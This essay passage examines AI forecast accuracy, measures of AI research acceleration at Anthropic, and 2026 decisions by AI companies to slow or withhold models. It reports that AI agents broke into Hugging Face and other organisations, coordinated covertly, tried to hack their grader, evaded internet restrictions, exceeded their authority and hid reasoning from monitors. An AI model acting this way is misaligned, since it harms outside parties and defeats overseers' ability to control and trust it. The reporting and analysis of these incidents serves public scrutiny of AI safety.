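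Both biases make the claim that organisations change only after harm look stronger than it is. They can also make forecasts look more reliable than they are, because people forget wrong warnings that were ignored. People tend to remember a wrong warning if an organisation acted on it. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The US government began a campaign to vaccinate the whole population and reached more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December after some vaccinated people developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

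A fair count would start from a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which would come true. It would record what each organisation did, what the precaution cost and whether the harm occurred. Companies could keep such a list of the warnings they receive, including those they reject, so that they don't have to judge how well they respond from memory.

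## How accurate AI forecasts are and whether warnings come in time

A few groups have kept lists of this kind for AI, recording questions that have a date and a measurable answer and checking them later. Nearly all of the questions are about what models will be able to do, rather than what harm will follow. The act-now-or-wait rule depends on both, because the probability of harm is the chance that a dangerous capability arrives multiplied by the chance that it then leads to harm. A forecaster who is good at estimating the first chance can still be poor at estimating the second.

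### Forecasts of what models can do

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). He checked the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the 2022 tournament that produced the extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. The institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and questioned a separate panel for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025).

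In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. The group assessed its own early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, asked experts in 2025 to predict the result of its experiment on how much AI tools help programmers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
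|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 (Steinhardt) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on images altered to fool the model, by June 2022 (Steinhardt) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Year an AI system reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (2022 tournament) | 2035 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | 2025 |
| Year an AI system matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test (biorisk panel) | After 2030 | 2025 |
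| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Change in the time experienced programmers need when they may use AI, early 2025 (METR) | 38–39% less | 19% more |

The largest errors on benchmarks were underestimates. On four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. These results are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be, because the same general progress in language models decided all four questions. The forecasters expected too much progress on climate technologies such as green hydrogen, so they were not sceptical of new technology in general.

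People do not consistently underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness, since *AI 2027* overestimated a test score. METR's experiment is a case where people did overestimate AI's usefulness. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random when they could use AI. They took longer with AI, yet afterwards still believed it had saved them time.

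The AI Futures Project compared AI progress in 2025 with the pace its scenario had predicted. Across the quantitative predictions, it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, so twelve months of actual progress matched roughly eight months of progress in the scenario. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

Company leaders have also made forecasts that proved too early. In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the software industry. Seventeen months later, Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its own products.

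On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025, so the expected wait got longer. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and the later date may prove less accurate. But the change shows how little weight a planner should put on a single predicted year.

A company that had relied on the superforecasters would have been ten years late for the Olympiad result, and one that had staffed a project to match *AI 2027* would have been ready too soon. A company can avoid guessing the date by using test results as its trigger, but it then depends on the tests.

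### Forecasts of harm

Experts have often predicted harm from AI, but seldom in a form that anyone can score. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts that ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Many of them worried about AI-generated material in that year's elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the examples involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The fear seems to have been exaggerated, but it is impossible to say by how much because the survey gave no probabilities.

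The biorisk panel's median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match the team of virologists. OpenAI's o3 met that condition in April 2025, before the panel's results were published. The panel was clearly wrong about the capability, but it may take decades to learn whether it was right about the harm. Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help to choose between the two estimates, because the chance of that happening is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%.

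Researchers can test an intermediate step, whether AI helps people do the laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices between June and August 2025 to work with either large language models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted five tasks, such as growing cells, that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who had used AI.

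In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

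Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With numbers this small, a rough 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about a fifth to almost three. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out that the models nearly tripled the small number who succeed. Such an increase would matter because a few people are enough to produce a catastrophic weapon.

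The result also applies to models that companies have since replaced several times, and to people who were new to using them for this purpose. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help available. More practice might close that gap even without a better model.

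The contrast between the two studies supports the view that test scores exaggerate what a novice can do in hands-on work. It does not show by how much for a 2026 model, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. Trial results also arrive late. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August and published in February, which is fairly quick, but by then the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

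### What makes a warning usable

A company can use a warning only if three conditions hold. It needs a measurement that still works at the level of capability in question. The result has to come early enough for the company to respond before the harm occurs. And someone has to be obliged to respond, because otherwise the result may lead only to discussion.

The second condition becomes harder to meet as progress accelerates. Let G be the gap between the tested capability and the harmful one, in months of progress at the old pace. Let v be the current pace relative to the old one, and T the number of months needed to interpret the result, make a decision and build the safeguard. The warning is long enough if

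**G / v > T.**

Suppose a test warns a company 12 months before a model is expected to become dangerous, and the safeguard takes eight months to prepare. The company has four months to spare. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, it has only six months to do eight months' work, even though the test was accurate and its staff did nothing wrong. It can regain the lost time by testing for an earlier sign of danger, preparing part of the safeguard in advance, or slowing the model's development.

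### Measurements that stop working

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes. It then fits a curve of roughly this form, where t is the length of the task, H is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ).

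To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including some the model usually fails. If the model completes nearly every task, the data fit a horizon just beyond the longest task almost as well as one ten times as long. METR can add longer tasks, but it then has to find people willing to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes.

By late 2025, METR was having difficulty measuring the time horizons of the strongest models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to a shortage of data. The choice of success rate mattered as much as this uncertainty, since the horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably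 measure horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models had reached that range.

METR's attempt to repeat its experiment on programmers failed for a different reason. More developers refused to take part than in the first study because they did not want to work without AI, so those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least (METR, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI was probably saving developers more time than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

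In both cases, the measurement became less useful just as the quantity it tracked became more important. Anthropic had the same trouble with its own tests. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

Harder benchmarks do not fully solve this. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, nobody can forecast scores on tests that do not exist yet, and scores on a new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one. A composite index can link old and new tests through models tested on both, but the index still depends on which tests its designers include.

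### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR had much better evidence for its estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

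The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

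Anthropic had given lower figures. In its public Risk Report in August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In September Anthropic had still not found a sustained doubling. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model and its tests, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

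| What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times the earlier rate |
| Growth of the index with newer unreleased models added (METR) | 1.9 times |
| Growth when METR includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| How much faster Anthropic's staff thought they worked with its best internal model | 12 times |

Much of the disagreement between METR and Anthropic comes from which models they counted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR had data on newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training ended between July and October. Someone who looked only at public releases would have seen less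 acceleration and noticed it later.

METR and Anthropic also use different baselines. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is twice the *fastest* sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR compared the past year with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, so a doubling on METR's measure could fall short of a doubling on Anthropic's. The 1.4 figure for all developers gives some support to that concern, but *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports another explanation for the gap, that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

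The threshold also requires that AI plausibly be the cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that share applies to the index, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, nonetheless thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Her reading is plausible, but the public figures do not establish it.

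METR treats the twelvefold figure from staff as very weak evidence because it comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack. But the figure is more consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress than it looks. Cotra shows why researchers would need to work far more than twice as fast for that to happen. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole increase, so they must arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.

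Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine as in a standard economic model:

rate of new methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power keeps growing as before, research labour must then rise by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times because easier ideas run out sooner when research moves faster. The result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and computing power are equally important, and it shows only that the poll and the index could both be right.

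### Whether the warning came in time

The acceleration that METR dates from October 2025 was hard to recognise while it was happening. Around May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was still "too early to tell". He noted that Anthropic's striking new model, Mythos, was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. His caution was reasonable, because it takes several models to confirm a change in trend, but those models can speed up further research while observers wait for the next one.

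Better-informed people were also surprised. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Thezvi also says the doubling came several months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which had run well ahead of events in 2025.

Reporting added a further delay. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months after the 15 July cutoff. If its progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic would have advanced as far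 in that time as it previously did in more than seven months.

METR's finding came before any catastrophe, but a company can use up its safety margin if it recognises too late that it has crossed a threshold. Outside review helped. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion of low risk, partly because it relied on a small survey with imprecise questions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

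Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Disclosure does have that drawback, but withholding the evidence also suits Anthropic commercially. Anthropic could show the full evidence to a regulator or a second independent reviewer without publishing it, so that the public would depend less on METR's judgement alone.

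The obligation to respond is the weakest part. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood. Anthropic's policy no longer promises a pause, so its decision later that month to delay training was voluntary. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A company with different leaders could have continued training after the same warning.

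### Whether the 2026 incidents were timely warnings

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed a serious fault and did little economic damage. It may have been a timely warning that a much larger attack was coming, or the agents may never have been close to causing a disaster. The limited damage is consistent with both explanations.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such an incident should change someone's mind. Suppose that the chance of a disaster is 5%. A smaller incident would come first 80% of the time if the danger is real, and would happen 40% of the time even if it is not, because poorly supervised agents cause trouble anyway. After the incident, the probability of disaster is

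(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 9.5%.

The incident nearly doubles the estimated probability of a disaster, which still remains unlikely. It would be much stronger evidence if such incidents almost never happened unless there was a larger danger. Cotra thinks METR's finding about the pace of research should change estimates of AI risk much more than the attack does, because the finding suggests much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

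Whether a warning came in time also depends on what happens later. In September, Amodei forecast a far more damaging swarm within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. If such an attack occurs, companies will have had at least eight months after the July incident to prepare, and investigators will ask how they used that time. If none occurs, people may conclude either that the companies repaired the fault in time or that Amodei was wrong, but they will not be able to tell which from the absence of an attack.

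Developers could learn more now by placing newer models in an isolated copy of the conditions that led to the July attack, first with the original faults and then with the repairs, and measuring how far the models get. If the newer models did much more damage with the faults in place but little after the repairs, that would be good evidence that the warning was real and that the companies had acted on it.

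## What has led AI companies to slow down or hold back models

Since 2019, AI companies have several times slowed a model's development, limited who could use it or declined to release it. The table lists the main cases. The prompt for each decision is the reason the company gave, while the kind of evidence is a judgement about what the company knew at the time.

| Date | Decision | Stated prompt | Kind of evidence | Cost |
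|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI releases a small GPT-2 and holds back the full model until November | Fear of fake news, impersonation and spam | Argument | Nine months' delay to a research release |
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic keeps the first Claude for internal testing | Fear of starting a race | Argument | Probably billions of dollars |
| February 2025 | Anthropic delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Staff warn that it might help make biological weapons | Forecast that tests did not confirm | Almost a week |
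| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards | It cannot rule out that the model needs them | Inconclusive tests | The safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI classifies ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Precaution | Inconclusive tests | The safeguards |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Measured capability | Much of a lead of several months |
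| August 2026 | OpenAI slows work on GPT-6 Astra | It cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities | Inconclusive tests | About a month, and slower research |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | The attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's capabilities | Near miss and tests | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| August 2026 | Anthropic suspends some cyber tests and training | Its models broke into outside systems | Observed incidents | Several weeks for the affected work |
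| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | Measured behaviour | A planned October release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay to its next training run | It wants better security and alignment first | Forecast, after other companies' near misses and its own | At least six weeks |

### Holding back a model because of an argument

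In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company had samples of the model's writing but no examples of anyone misusing it. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it released a small version first. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

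By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely higher than the 6.72 they gave the version OpenAI had released in August. Also in August, two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

GPT-2 caused little traceable harm. People later used stronger models for scams and impersonation, so OpenAI was roughly right about the kinds of misuse but expected them several years too early. The low level of visible misuse in 2019 doesn't show that holding the model back prevented anything, because anyone could get the graduates' copy from August. But the delay had few drawbacks for OpenAI, and it gave researchers time to study the smaller versions before the company released the full model, which it could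 not undo.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model in 2022 was much more expensive. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company had about 50 employees and had just trained a chatbot far more powerful than any that Amodei had seen. He kept it for internal testing because he feared that releasing it would start a race to build more dangerous systems. The race began anyway about three months later, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

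Amodei was right that a good chatbot could start a race, but Anthropic's restraint did almost nothing to prevent it, so under the act-now-or-wait rule, p was high and r was close to zero. He told TIME that he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

A third case, from February 2025, shows that a company can sometimes check a forecast quickly. Members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and he was completing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, he postponed the launch for more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Amodei called the delay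 painful, but it was short and worthwhile because the results could have changed the decision.

### Tests that could not rule out the danger

When tests cannot rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold, a company can treat the model as if it has, which is called a *precautionary classification*. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to make a virus like the one that causes Covid-19. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had not yet set out detailed warning tests for the next safety level, which it had promised in 2023 to do by then.

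OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company classified the system as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI announced the classification and began releasing the system the same day.

Neither classification stopped a release. Both companies had been preparing safeguards for months, so by then the main additional burdens were running them and refusing some legitimate requests. The companies may have been able to act on such weak evidence because a false alarm would have done little harm.

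OpenAI's decision on Astra in August 2026 was also based on a danger it could not rule out, but it caused weeks of disruption, while the other case led to a same-day launch. The main reason was that OpenAI had prepared for the other threshold but had not specified the safeguards for its Critical level in advance. It needed 25 days from its first announcement to judge the new safeguards good enough for release.

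Tests of Claude Mythos Preview gave clearer evidence of risk. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix their own systems first. This can reduce the eventual harm as well as delay it, if the access controls work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

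Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was not entirely the company's choice, because the White House blocked an expansion of access during those months. But it was probably the largest sacrifice any AI company had made because of a measured capability, and Anthropic made it before anyone had used the model to do serious damage.

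### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Amodei wrote that the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and had tried to break into the system that graded their work.

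OpenAI could have noticed earlier that its agents were able to coordinate, which was itself a warning. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and it discovered this only after the attack on another company.

Other companies then reported incidents of their own, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. After the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the incident, Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

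In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some pre-release cybersecurity tests and its higher-risk reinforcement learning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

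Events supported his criticism within weeks. In late September OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI had therefore either resumed training in August with controls that did not prevent another failure, or not yet dealt with an earlier one.

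These incidents affected training more than any earlier forecast had. The earlier decisions were mostly about who could use a finished model. In July the harm came from models being tested inside the company, so restricting public access would not have prevented it. OpenAI also had immediate reasons to act, because another company had been attacked and OpenAI was being asked to explain why.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

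On 28 September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI withheld this model because of how it behaved in tests, before it had harmed any customer. But the fault resembled what OpenAI's agents had done in July, which probably made the test results harder to dismiss. A company can learn from a near miss which test results to take seriously, as well as how likely a disaster is.

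Several academics commented on the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He pointed out that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that if OpenAI only trained the model to do better on the tests it had failed, the underlying fault might remain. He wanted independent oversight of the decision and evidence that any improvement extended to new situations. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield thought that slowing down was irrelevant without rules that governments could enforce.

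Barez's warning will apply to any successor OpenAI releases. If the new model passes the same tests, outsiders will not know whether the company has corrected the fault or only trained the model to pass.

### Why some companies kept going

Google did not slow down in the same way. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, twelve days after disclosing that Gemini had broken into three companies, but it limited access at first. After Anthropic filed to list its shares in late October, thezvi described Argon in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as still in an evaluation period.

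Google's reasons for going ahead are harder to establish. According to Tech Trenches, the company's head of AI, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a testing gate for frontier models in July. If he thinks every developer should have to pass the same check, he may see little value in Google pausing alone. Google could also treat the break-ins as a failure of the test rather than the model. Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration, and Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving internet access on.

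Correcting the configuration errors prevents the same accident but does not explain why a model attacked a real organisation once it had the opportunity, so attributing a near miss to those errors can make it seem more reassuring than it should. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes one case in which an early Anthropic model gained control of an outside system and accessed someone's personal data while pursuing an impossible task. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had deliberately tried to escape oversight or had coordinated with one another, which is one reason to consider these cases less alarming than the one at OpenAI.

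Companies also argue that a careful developer should not leave AI development to a careless one. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued that Anthropic should not drop out if, for example, a fast race has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic finishes first and a 60% chance when anyone else does.

Let w be the chance that Anthropic finishes first. If it stays in the race, the chance of a good outcome is

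0.8w + 0.6(1 − w),

which is above 60% for any w above zero. The argument leaves out the possibility that Anthropic's presence makes everyone else hurry. Suppose that this lowers both figures by 10 percentage points and that w is 40%. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 58%, and Anthropic would do slightly better to leave. The answer therefore depends on how much a company speeds up its rivals by competing with them, which is what worried Amodei in 2022.

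In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. He does not estimate the size of this acceleration, and a company's leaders have a strong interest in believing that it is small.

### Pressure from employees

In July 2026 an open letter called for companies and governments to prepare to coordinate the pace of AI development. Anthropic acknowledged at the end of August that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed it. According to Thezvi, people were already debating the letter when details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, and the attack made many of them far more alarmed. Forecasts had already given the signatories a reason to call for preparation, and the attack made their case more persuasive to others.

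The letter may have influenced companies in a way that outside critics could not, because frontier companies compete for a small number of researchers, who can slow a project by leaving. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic by November. One former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

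In November, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models might become too capable to release safely. Some of these models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or producing misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Some researchers wanted to restrict access, while others questioned whether to train more capable models before better safety methods were available.

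The sources were anonymous, and the report gave no test results that outsiders could assess. Employees may also see a worrying example without knowing how rare it is. But their concerns deserve some weight because they had access to the models and little obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. If models do hide their reasoning from monitors, companies will find it harder to use test results to decide when to act.

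### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend and value. Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

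Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work. Dozens of technical employees had already transferred, and the company was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of teams that build its models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the second group alone was about 2% of its workforce, and a larger share of the people who train models.

Anthropic probably made the decision well before it announced it. Its 26 October filing for a stock-market listing disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) attributes the delay to safeguards against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic has not clearly confirmed that the two delays are the same, but Tech Trenches treats them as one, and the stage of training,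 approximate length and security purpose all match.

If it was the same delay, several explanations that seemed natural in late November can be ruled out. Anthropic decided before 5 November, when METR published its finding about the company's pace, although Anthropic already had its own figures. It also decided before the November protest and before rumours spread that its AI had made a breakthrough against encryption. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* reports that Anthropic said on 1 December that it had found a way to undo one type of encryption, but that the result had no practical consequences for current security systems.

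### Which evidence moved Anthropic

Amodei's September essay gave the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration of AI research as reasons to slow down. The November statement that no incident prompted the delay is consistent with this. It rules out a particular break-in, theft or accident as the cause, but the summer's events may still have persuaded Anthropic to demand a higher standard of safety before training its next model.

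Anthropic appears to have delayed for weight security because of a forecast. There are no reports of anyone stealing the weights of its frontier models, and it was preparing for the theft of a more capable model that it had not yet trained. The delay was also for alignment, and by then Anthropic had seen both its own models and OpenAI's break into outside systems. Amodei asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own, so the incident probably contributed to Anthropic's higher standard.

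Amodei dates the acceleration in AI research to the same summer as the attack, so the timing doesn't show how much each kind of evidence contributed to the delay. But Anthropic had published forecasts about automated research for years without delaying a training run because of them, and in February 2026 it had dropped its promise to pause. The incident was therefore probably necessary for the alignment part of the delay, or at least brought it forward. The security part might well have happened without the incident.

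Anthropic would also bear much of the loss if its model weights were stolen, so s in the act-now-or-wait rule is much larger for theft than for most AI disasters. A criminal or foreign state could use the weights to harm the public, but a competitor could also use them to take Anthropic's customers. The company had a reason to protect its weights even if it cared only about profit, so this part of the delay is weaker evidence that it would give up profit for other people's safety.

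The filing and the essay also described the purpose of the delay differently. EconoTimes and Hindustan Times mention only protection against theft in their accounts of the filing, while the essay added alignment. Anthropic may have broadened the purpose after October, or the filing may have emphasised the part investors would find easiest to understand. Internal records from October could show which explanation is right.

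### Publicity, the stock market and regulation

The delay was also good publicity, and Amodei is fairly open that this is part of Anthropic's strategy. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Other companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He wants precautions to attract staff and customers so that rivals will copy them, and a delay can only do this if people hear about it. A wish for publicity is therefore compatible with a sincere concern about safety, but it gives the company a reason to exaggerate how much it gave up.

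Tech Trenches makes the best case for doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers to refine them, as it would have done anyway. This is plausible, because Anthropic had newly trained models it had not released.

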